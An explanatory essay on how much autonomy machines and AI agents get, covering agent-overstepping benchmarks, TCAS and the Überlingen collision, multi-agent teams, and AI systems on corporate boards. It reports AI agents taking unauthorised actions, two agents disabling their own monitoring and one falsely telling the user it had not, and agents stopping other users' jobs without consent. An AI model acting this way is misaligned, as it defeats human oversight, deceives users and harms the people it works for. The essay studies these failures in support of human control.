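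More reasoning barely changed how often agents overstepped overall. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). Of the completed runs, 19.1 per cent included an unauthorised action, so a company that gives agents more autonomy for completing their tasks would give it to many that had overstepped.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of work, but this doesn't prove that asking caused it. The benchmark also makes asking look more effective than it is, because its simulated user refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas real users approve many of them.

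Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from cases in which agents had already gone wrong, and ordinary work probably contains fewer such situations. However, the benchmark may also have missed some overstepping, because it counted only the unauthorised actions its designers had listed and its tasks were short.

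In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which agents weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One had been told not to send messages during a search, and treated this as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. The other removed monitoring while moving a program, then falsely told the user it hadn't. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

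Both agents gained more freedom without a higher official level, because less monitoring gave people less chance to stop them. An agent should therefore have no access to the controls that limit or monitor it. A company can tell a refund agent never to pay more than €100, or it can make the payment system reject anything larger. Only the payment system's limit still works if the agent misreads its instructions. But software can enforce only limits that somebody can state exactly. No payment system can check whether a refund was fair, so some limits will still depend on the agent's judgement and on people who review its work.

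### Which decisions people should keep

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them, such as when a car has to brake. A crewless ship that has lost contact can't get approval at all. People also make mistakes that machines would avoid, as when Anthropic's testers approved commands that an automated check blocked.

Good reasons to let a machine act are weaker reasons to let it decide how much it may do. A machine can't be held responsible for the harm it causes, and people who stop doing a job may lose the skill to take it over again. Mistakes can also spread further, since thousands of copies of one system may make the same error on the same day, while a thousand clerks will usually make different ones. Letting a system lower its own autonomy, for example by asking for help, is safer than letting it raise it. If it needs more freedom in an emergency, people can authorise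 that in advance.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would forbid what OpenAI's two agents did, but models would also fail some tasks because a rule was badly written. The draft is itself only a written limit. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

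In November the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should keep. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), written for Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees thought people would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control".

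Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro's Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He opposes letting AI govern, but is more open to letting it do particular jobs. He thinks more freedom for AI is often desirable in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish, and that it "will save a lot of lives" (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026, reprinted from Axios).

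The two sides may be closer than the headlines suggest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with Amodei's reply. All of these executives work for companies that sell AI, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before, so each had a commercial reason to sound responsible.

Amodei's distinction is easy to apply to a cancer drug but harder to a public office, because software that decides who gets housing benefit both completes a task and exercises power over the applicants. An office could let the software check the arithmetic and still require an official to decide disputed cases, provided the official has time to read them.

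Amodei also said that AI's ability to improve itself may need limits. The Straits Times adds that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September. Some members of the US Congress want to take this choice away from developers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) covers a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Legislators would have to decide whether that ban covers a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code but leaves its underlying model unchanged.

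Speed is an especially strong argument for autonomy in a ship's missile defences, which may have only seconds to respond. The argument is much weaker for an attack that a commander has planned for days, where a mistake may kill people who had no say in the matter. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Until governments agree on binding rules, each state decides how much autonomy its own weapons have, and a state that expects more autonomy to bring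 a military advantage has little reason to choose less.

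## How machines decide among themselves

A level of autonomy usually applies to one machine. When many machines share a factory floor, an airspace or a budget, the result depends on how their choices combine, and often no person chooses it. Sometimes each machine reacts to conditions the others have helped create, without any agreement between them. In other cases they exchange messages until they agree on a common plan.

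### Parts that choose their own route

From 2004 to 2012, the Bremen research centre where Böse and Windt wrote their catalogue of criteria studied factories and transport networks in which the goods make many of the decisions. A part or parcel does this through a program that collects data, chooses the next step and starts it, which is roughly how Windt and colleagues define autonomous control. Armbruster, De Beer and colleagues justify this approach in *Autonomous control of production networks using a pheromone approach* on the grounds that a central plan fails when demand fluctuates strongly or something unforeseen goes wrong.

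In *Dynamics of Autonomous Control in Production Logistics*, Scholz-Reiter and Jagalski simulated a factory that makes three products, with three production lines and three stages of work. Any machine can process any product, but it takes 2 hours for the one that suits it best and 2.5 or 3 hours for the others. Orders for each product rise and fall over a month, with peaks at different times.

In the first control method, the queue length estimator, a part chooses its next machine before each stage. For each machine, it adds its own processing time to those of the parts already waiting there, then goes to the machine with the lowest total. In this hypothetical example, a type A part joins line 2 because line 2 has the lower total, although line 1 would process the part faster.

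| Line | Work already waiting | Time for this part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three A parts, 6 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 | Two B parts, 4 hours | 2.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 3 | Two C parts, 4 hours | 3 hours | 7 hours |

The second method copies ants, which mark their paths with scents called pheromones. Each part that leaves a machine records how long it waited and how long the work took. Later parts of the same type tend to go to the machines with the best records. Each record fades, so older times count for less. If it lost 10 per cent of its strength every hour, about 35 per cent would remain after ten hours. The program occasionally sends a part by another route, chosen at random, because otherwise the records would not show that a slow machine had become fast again.

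In both methods, a part that joins a queue makes the next part less likely to join it, so the flow spreads over the machines without negotiation or anyone planning it.

### Comparisons with central planning

For comparison, Scholz-Reiter and Jagalski ran the factory with every part fixed to its preferred line. Parts took 9 hours 55 minutes on average to pass through, and 19 hours 48 minutes at worst. With the queue length estimator, the average fell to 8 hours 7 minutes and the worst case to 14 hours 42 minutes. No part can get through in less than 6 hours, so the method removed nearly half of the avoidable time from the average.

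The fixed routing is a weak baseline, though, because it kept sending parts to their preferred line however long the queue became. A central computer with the same queue data could have sent the parts to the same machines as the estimator did, so the result shows the value of reacting to current queues more than the value of letting parts decide. In later simulations in Bremen that used stronger planning methods, the advantage of autonomous control depended on the conditions. *Potentials and Limitations of Autonomously Controlled Production Systems* (Scholz-Reiter, Görges and Rekersbrink, 2011) concludes that autonomous control does better in highly dynamic situations, and classical planning in well-defined ones where less changes.

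The ant method has a weakness when machines need time to switch between products, because a record of past times doesn't show which product a machine is set up for now. When switching took between 10 and 60 minutes, an average of 8.65 parts piled up at the first stage. Scholz-Reiter and Jagalski then let the machines take parts of the same type first, and added a second record of the current set-up that faded faster. The average fell to 5.51 parts. Combining this with the queue length estimator lowered it only slightly more, to 5.44.

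Windt and colleagues compared six methods in larger simulated factories. When no machines broke down, parts took clearly longer to get through the factory with the two methods that guided them by what had happened to earlier parts.

Böse and Windt expected performance to fall beyond some level of autonomy. Two studies using data from a real supplier to power plants reached different results. In 2009, Scholz-Reiter, Görges and Philipp raised autonomy by putting more groups of machines under autonomous control, and found no such fall. In 2014, Philipp changed the control method itself and found that performance rose with autonomy but fell at the highest level, perhaps because the objects' behaviour became chaotic. The highest level therefore meant different things in the two studies. A factory manager can't take a best level of autonomy from either one and would have to simulate their own factory.

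Some of the Bremen methods include bargaining. In a simulated terminal for new cars, each arriving car requested a parking space, the free areas returned their driving times, and the car chose the shortest. This saved 112 working days a year compared with fixed rules. Parking is a good place to start because a car that picked a poor space lost only a few minutes.

### Two aircraft agree on who climbs

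Airliners use a similar exchange of messages when they come dangerously close. Each carries a collision avoidance system, usually TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It first warns the crew of traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken order such as "climb" or "descend".

When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both units pick the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number switches to the opposite one. The pilots then fly the manoeuvre the units have chosen.

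Air traffic controllers have no part in this. *TCAS RA Reversal*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, quotes the European agency EUROCONTROL as saying that the system takes no account of the controller's clearance or the pilot's intentions. This independence helps when a controller has made a mistake, but it also means that a crew can receive opposite orders from the controller and the system.

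### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The Swiss company Skyguide was controlling both flights as they approached each other at the same height over southern Germany. The times below combine those from the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives with intervals that the journalist Learmount reported from the flight recorders and the controller's tapes.

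| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns the Boeing's crew of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's crew had begun to descend when they heard the order to climb. They kept descending, and Learmount suggests that the controller's second call may have confirmed their decision. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS at once and also descended, and all 71 people aboard the two planes died in the collision.

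The Tupolev's pilots did not break a clear rule. The rules of ICAO, the UN agency for aviation, left pilots responsible for taking whatever action would best avert a collision. ICAO's technical guidance did warn against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, especially when two systems had coordinated. But a pilot's guide to TCAS described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, so a crew could reasonably think the controller's instructions took priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators criticised this ambiguity because national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the rules differently. They criticised Skyguide most widely, partly for its training and safety management.

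There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. The pilots saw each other, and the aircraft missed by about 35 feet, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012). US rules already required crews to follow TCAS in such a conflict. ICAO made this the international rule in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

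### When machines have agreed and a person disagrees

The two aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS, with the Tupolev climbing and the Boeing descending, or if both had followed the controller, with the Tupolev descending and the Boeing staying level. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

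Stopping a single warehouse vehicle replaces its decision with a person's, but overriding one of two coordinated vehicles leaves the other carrying out half of a plan. A supervisor who dislikes what two vehicles have agreed on at a crossing should therefore have a control that stops both, because waving one through could send it into the path of the other.

ICAO had good reasons to let TCAS prevail over the controller when their instructions conflict. TCAS updates its data on nearby aircraft every second and coordinates both aircraft's manoeuvres, while the controller at Überlingen could not see the instructions the two units had given the crews. There was also no time for anyone to explain the conflict. The rule is still a human decision, because governments considered the question in advance and authorised the machines to prevail in one narrow kind of emergency, for less than a minute at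 a time.

The same reasoning does little to justify deferring to machines in slower disputes. If two companies' scheduling programs agree that a lorry should wait until morning and the dock manager objects, there is time to ask why and perhaps learn that the lorry contains vaccines.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, TCAS II has since been improved in version 7.1 to better handle cases in which one aircraft manoeuvres against its advisory and both end up climbing or descending together. The system can then reverse an order, so that a crew told to descend hears "climb, climb now". EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists this version among the systems now mandatory in Europe.

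### Four ways for vehicles to cooperate

SAE's J3016 levels describe a single vehicle. A separate document, J3216, sorts the messages that automated vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment into four classes of increasing cooperation. *CDA cooperation classes* (2025), part of a public glossary from the EU-funded project FAME, explains these classes.

| Class | The message, in effect | What the receiver has to do | Example |
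|---|---|---|---|
| A: status-sharing | Here I am, and this is what I see | Nothing | A car reports its speed |
| B: intent-sharing | This is what I plan to do | Nothing | A car announces a lane change |
| C: agreement-seeking | Let's do this together | Accept, reject or discuss a plan | Two cars settle who merges first |
| D: prescriptive | Do this | Obey, under an earlier arrangement | A roadside unit directs a merge |

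The main change in authority comes between classes B and C. In class B, a car that receives notice of another's lane change may slow down or ignore it, but in class C it takes part in a collective decision. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) therefore requires each participant to be both able and authorized to agree. The two vehicles that traded right of way at the warehouse crossing were in class C.

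A vehicle in class C may still depart from the plan if circumstances change, and every vehicle has to drive competently whatever the others do. This helps protect against a collision like the one at Überlingen, where the Boeing's descent was safe only if the Tupolev climbed. It also limits what cooperation can achieve, because a car can't follow another as closely if it must be ready for that car to depart from the plan.

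According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), class D rests on an existing understanding that certain parties will obey certain commands, rather than on the receiver's willingness at the time. A transport authority might be able to command all traffic, and a fleet operator its own vehicles. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge in which roadside equipment gives the orders and the vehicles support it with class A or C messages. The current edition of J3216 adds that automated driving doesn't need such cooperation to be safe.

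### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can discuss a plan in ordinary language, but in two studies from autumn 2026, groups of agents usually did worse than a single agent that did the whole job.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave agents jobs with a safety goal and a business goal that they could not both meet. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95 per cent target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms, so the agents had to choose which target to miss.

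In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same AI model. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6.

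Better models don't necessarily make worse teams. In a second task, a program that recommends news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company can't predict how a team of copies will behave from tests of one agent, or how the same team will handle one task from its results on another.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people. In 77 scenarios, several users needed something from the same limited resource. Either one coordinator served them all, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

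| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for a software release | Value of the changes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, users ordered food or booked trips together, and one of them had a special request. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the teams did.

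Every user tells the coordinator everything, an advantage it might not have in real life. Two companies competing for the same dock, for example, may not want to share an agent. The scores for the computing budget measure total value, using weights the researchers assigned, so a user whose job came last might still prefer an agent that fought for it. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good joint result doesn't show that the agents stayed within their permissions.

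### How a group loses responsibility

In the sepsis task, each programmer had only one module of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these things less often than the single agent. Some agents that noticed the harm ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job.

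Diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use after experiments in the 1960s on bystanders who failed to help in an emergency, also occurs among agents. It comes partly from their habit of keeping to an assigned task, which is otherwise useful. Eight agents can all stay within their limits and still leave a fault in the connection between their modules.

The researchers then tried various changes to the team. This table shows the average gain over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, and how much of that gain the testing, discovery and fixing could account for.

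| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

One of the eight programmers, the safety lead, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the complete program had to achieve. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own modules, but it did little to make them test more. This may be why the safety lead and the document worked best together.

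Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work. The gain from the group chat could be due to chance. Responsibility apparently has to belong to one agent that also has the authority to act on it. That authority gives the agent more autonomy, so the company should limit what it can change.

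The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The analysis is statistical and can't prove that the missing tests caused the harm. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five came from Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers.

Paliskara and colleagues found other ways for a group to fail. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the clinic, when patients' details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed to book some urgent patients in time. For 80 per cent of those patients, at least one agent eventually had all the facts, but the team still didn't act on them.

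The remedy depended on the failure. For the computing budget, adding an agent told to put the most valuable jobs first helped groups of every size, and groups of 4 and 8 then beat the coordinator. In the clinic, instructing Opus 5 to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call raised its success rate from 71 to 95 per cent.

Having a lead made almost no difference to the group orders. Other agents had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but it had reached that agent's working context in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong. Opus 5 agents honoured the request 46 per cent of the time when they simply tried again, 47 per cent with a lead, and 73 per cent when the ordering system blocked the purchase until the agent had read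 its messages.

### Limits on each machine and on all of them

Limits on each machine do not by themselves limit the joint outcome. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) demonstrates this with groups of nine agents that had read the same record and made requests for a shared resource. Each group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups of agents based on a model called Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents also saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each agent saw a different number.

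Across 24 groups, the agents chose option A 160 times out of 216 in the first case and 158 times in the second, so their overall preference barely changed. The choices were just spread better among the groups. Examining the agents one at a time would have shown almost no difference.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied agents that compete for a resource without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. Smarter agents can produce a worse result for the group, though overload almost disappeared when there was plenty for everyone.

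Suppose one route to the loading dock in the invented warehouse crosses a raised platform that can bear 6 tonnes. The safety officer limits each vehicle to 1.5 tonnes, including its load. One morning a fallen rack blocks the other route. Five vehicles, each weighing 1.4 tonnes, estimate the queues, find that the platform is now the fastest way and drive onto it. Together they weigh 7 tonnes, so the platform may collapse even though every vehicle has kept to its limit and chosen an aisle it had permission to use.

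A lower weight limit for each vehicle would only postpone the problem. With a limit of 1.2 tonnes, five vehicles could weigh 6 tonnes in total, but a sixth could bring the total to 7.2. The platform is safe only if the number of vehicles multiplied by the weight limit is no more than 6 tonnes, so somebody has to limit the number of vehicles as well. If each vehicle can weigh up to 1.5 tonnes, the safety officer can allow four on the platform at once.

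If only four vehicles are allowed on a platform at once, a single controller should issue four passes, one at a time, and take each back when a vehicle leaves. The vehicles can't reliably enforce the limit by counting one another, because when three are on the platform, two more may both detect a free place and enter at the same moment. A vehicle without a pass waits at the edge, and keeps waiting if it loses contact with the controller.

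The count is useful only if the haulage contractor's vehicles also need passes. The contractor would have to accept this before its vehicles enter the site, which makes the controller's orders what SAE calls prescriptive cooperation. The vehicles can still negotiate which of them gets the next pass.

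## Machines as members of boards and voting bodies

When people vote on a decision, a machine can supply information, draft the options, vote as somebody's delegate, or vote in its own name.

| Role | What the machine does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | Reports figures and risks | The question, the options and every vote |
| Drafting options | Writes the proposals that go to a vote | The choice among them, and whether to ask for others |
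| Voting as a delegate | Casts a vote that belongs to somebody | The instructions, and the power to withdraw them |
| Voting in its own name | Casts a vote that belongs to no person | The other votes, and whether the machine keeps its seat |

Supplying information gives a machine influence, because directors can't discuss a risk they haven't heard of. Drafting proposals gives it more, because a board that sees three ways to close a factory may never consider keeping it open. In both roles, though, a proposal passes only if people vote for it. A person who appoints a machine as their delegate stops judging each question but can withdraw the delegation. A machine that votes in its own name can change the result with a vote that no person cast.

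Directors at Lloyds Banking Group are trying out an AI "board bot" that reviews confidential papers, helps them prepare for meetings and checks for bias in decisions, according to Retail Banker International. Published accounts sometimes confuse advising a board with voting on it. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) states that VITAL, a system that a Hong Kong investment firm appointed in 2014, earned voting rights. Fortune (2024) reports only that a managing partner said VITAL helped the board make more "logical decisions".

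### SKAI in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna is a state fund that owns stakes in many of Kazakhstan's largest companies, and the government is its only shareholder. On 26 September 2025 the government elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses the board's decisions since 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as an independent board member with voting rights. The vote extends to strategic, financial and governance matters, as Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

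It is less clear how SKAI has used its vote. At its first meeting, it supplied information, reporting that the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers had risen by 75 per cent to 721 billion tenge, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The attendance table in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election, but not how it voted.

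By 2026 the fund and its companies were describing SKAI more modestly. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it as one of eight members but not as one of the four independent directors. In *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft share-listing document, the fund's railway company calls it an "additional member on a pilot basis". The stock exchange, KASE, was less careful in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), which counts SKAI as one of "eight people" on the board.

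Under Kazakh law each director has one vote, and a simple majority of those attending decides. Suppose all eight members, SKAI and seven people, attend and the chairman has no casting vote. Without SKAI, four of the seven people could pass a proposal. If SKAI votes against them, the result is four to four and the proposal fails. If only three people are in favour, SKAI's support brings the total to four, which is still not a majority. SKAI can therefore block a proposal that a bare majority of the people support, but it can't pass one that they reject.

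SKAI's seat may also affect the quorum, which by law must be at least half the members. A board of seven people would need at least four of them present. If SKAI counts toward the quorum, three people and SKAI might be enough.

The other directors can outvote SKAI, and the government can remove it, but nobody has to defend its vote if it blocks a good investment.

### An observer in Abu Dhabi

Aiden Insight, the AI system on the board of the Abu Dhabi investment company IHC, has no vote. IHC (2024) created the position of AI observer for it, with tasks that include assessing risks, supporting strategic planning and monitoring ethics and compliance. In May 2025 IHC introduced a second version, which recommended ways to deal with rising tax and finance costs, according to Zawya. Bana and Julka's survey of August 2026 mentions no change in Aiden's status. Aiden only advises the directors, who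 can ignore its advice but remain responsible for what they do with it.

An observer can have more influence than a voting member. If five directors follow the advice of Aiden, an observer, it has influenced five votes, whereas SKAI, a voting member, has only one. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74 per cent of executives said they had more confidence in business advice from AI than from colleagues or friends.

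It therefore matters who makes the observer. IHC said in 2024 that the technology company G42 was developing Aiden with Microsoft. Fortune reports that G42 and IHC both belong to a business empire controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who also chairs IHC. Few people would call a G42 employee an independent monitor of compliance at IHC, and the same doubt applies to G42's software.

### Delegates that vote with tokens

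A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is an online organisation that runs largely on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed rules automatically. *Governance of Things* (Wagener, 2022) explains that members usually have votes in proportion to the tokens they own or the capital they have put in. With delegated voting, a member can vote personally on one question and delegate their vote on another to someone who knows more about it.

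That delegate could be an AI agent. The Near Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency network, said in 2025 that it was developing AI delegates to vote on behalf of its members. Suppose a member tells such an agent to oppose any spending above €10,000, and the DAO then votes on a €12,000 security audit. An agent that follows the instruction strictly votes no, even if the audit would protect the member's money. An agent with more discretion might vote yes, but then the member has to trust its judgement.

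Wagener points out that smart contracts could force delegates to vote exactly as their voters instructed. He expects this to conflict with the constitutions of many democracies, where elected representatives answer only to their own conscience. That objection largely doesn't apply to an AI delegate, which has no recognised freedom of conscience.

The member can withdraw the delegation before the vote closes if they notice what the agent is about to do. Once the vote closes, a smart contract may pay out the money immediately, and the payment can be very hard to reverse. In 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO and took about $50 million in cryptocurrency. The developers and users of the Ethereum network had to change the shared ledger to return the money.

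The law generally treats a program as a tool, so a member who lets a software agent vote for them will probably be held responsible for its vote. In 2023 a US federal court let a case proceed on the theory that holders of a DAO's voting tokens were partners who could share liability for customers' losses. Under that theory, a member could be liable for the results of a proposal that only their agent had read.

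### Who may be a director

Kazakhstan's company law seems to rule out SKAI as a director. In the translation on Adilet, a Kazakh legal database, Article 54 of the law on joint stock companies allows only an individual to be a director. It also forbids directors from transferring their functions to anyone else.

*AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), by the Central Asian law firm Unicase, reports that when an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund cited a separate law under which the sole shareholder elects its board. Unicase replies that this provision establishes who elects the directors but does not change the rules on who is eligible. Unicase's reading seems stronger, because otherwise the government could elect anything as a director.

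Unicase also asks who signs SKAI's ballot when directors vote without meeting. Only five of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 took place in person, so at least one of the six that SKAI joined must have used absentee ballots. If an employee filled in or signed SKAI's ballot, a court might decide that a director had transferred its functions to somebody else.

A court challenge is possible but unlikely. Only a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against a decision, can bring one. The government is the only shareholder, and it chose SKAI. Unicase still advises investors who do business with the fund to get a written promise of compensation if a court cancels a decision.

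According to Bana and Julka, most jurisdictions require directors to be natural persons (human beings). Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires this of every director. Britain requires each company to have at least one human director and has allowed other companies to fill the remaining seats. An AI system can't fill those seats because it is neither a human nor a company.

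Some legislatures have gone further and denied AI legal personality, the status that lets a person or company own property, sign contracts and be sued. Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Kazakh law doesn't recognise AI as a legal person either, so anyone harmed by a decision by Samruk-Kazyna's board would have to bring a claim against the fund or the people involved.

None of these laws stops a human director from voting exactly as a program advises. Bana and Julka note that some legal scholars would let boards treat AI output like advice from an outside expert. Directors must still use their own judgement, and can't escape a claim of negligence by blaming the program. But this duty is hard to enforce, because it is difficult to tell from a single vote how a director reached it.

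### Whose views the machine represents

Samruk-Kazyna describes SKAI as independent but has not given enough support for that claim. A system that learns from a board's past decisions may repeat that board's habits. If earlier directors nearly always approved pipelines, SKAI may tend to approve them too.

SKAI also runs on a supercomputer that belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. Under the fund's rules, directors with a conflict of interest don't vote on the matter. A human director who depended this much on Kazakhtelecom would probably have to abstain from voting on the company's budget.

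Bana and Julka's best argument for AI in boardrooms is that directors depend on managers for information about the company they oversee. With AI, directors could compare the managers' reports with market data and old board papers. This works only if the managers don't control the AI. Unicase notes that people have to upload SKAI's documents and configure its role in meetings. If those people work for the managers, the AI may just repeat the managers' view to the board.

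### Copied votes

An agent can be copied in seconds, which matters if each agent or account gets a vote. In a club with one vote per account, a member who runs ten agents on ten accounts gets ten votes.

When each token carries one vote, an agent gains no votes by copying itself, since 100 tokens carry 100 votes whether one agent or ten hold them. But this gives richer members more power. Some organisations therefore use quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens spent. A member who spends 100 tokens gets 10 votes, and one who spends 10,000 gets only 100.

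Under quadratic voting, copying pays again. A member who divides N tokens equally among k accounts gets

k × √(N/k) = √(kN)

votes. With 100 tokens, one account gives 10 votes, four give 20, and a hundred give 100. An organisation that wants to limit the power of wealth must therefore check that different accounts belong to different people. It should count votes by principal, however many agents each principal runs.

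Votes can also become concentrated without any cheating. If 400 members with 10 tokens each choose the same popular AI delegate, one model controls 4,000 votes. The company that makes the model could then change all those votes with one update.

### Copies add no judgement

People often trust a majority more than a single expert, which is reasonable if the voters judge independently. Suppose three such voters each answer a question correctly 80 per cent of the time. The majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 89.6 per cent of the time. Three copies of one model that always agree are right 80 per cent of the time, the same as one copy.

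A unanimous vote among identical copies is also misleading. If three voters are each right 80 per cent of the time and judge independently, their unanimous votes are right 98.5 per cent of the time (0.512 out of 0.520). If the three are identical copies, their unanimous votes are right only 80 per cent of the time, although the minutes would look the same.

The next table applies this to a board of five, where every member is right 80 per cent of the time and the people judge independently of one another and of the model.

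| Seats held by copies of one model | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None or one | 94.2% |
| Two | 89.6% |
| Three or more | 80.0% |

A single machine does no harm here, because it judges as well as a person and makes different mistakes. With two copies of the machine, the board does no better than three people voting without the machines. With three, the copies outvote everyone else, so the people's votes cannot change the result.

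Real voters fall between full independence and identical voting. Copies of a model sometimes give different answers, and human directors share mistakes because they read the same papers. Models from different makers may also share mistakes, since they have learned from much of the same text. A company can test for shared mistakes by giving the voters past questions whose answers it now knows. Two independent voters who are each right 80 per cent of the time will both be wrong on about 4 per cent of questions, while two identical ones will both be wrong on 20 per cent.

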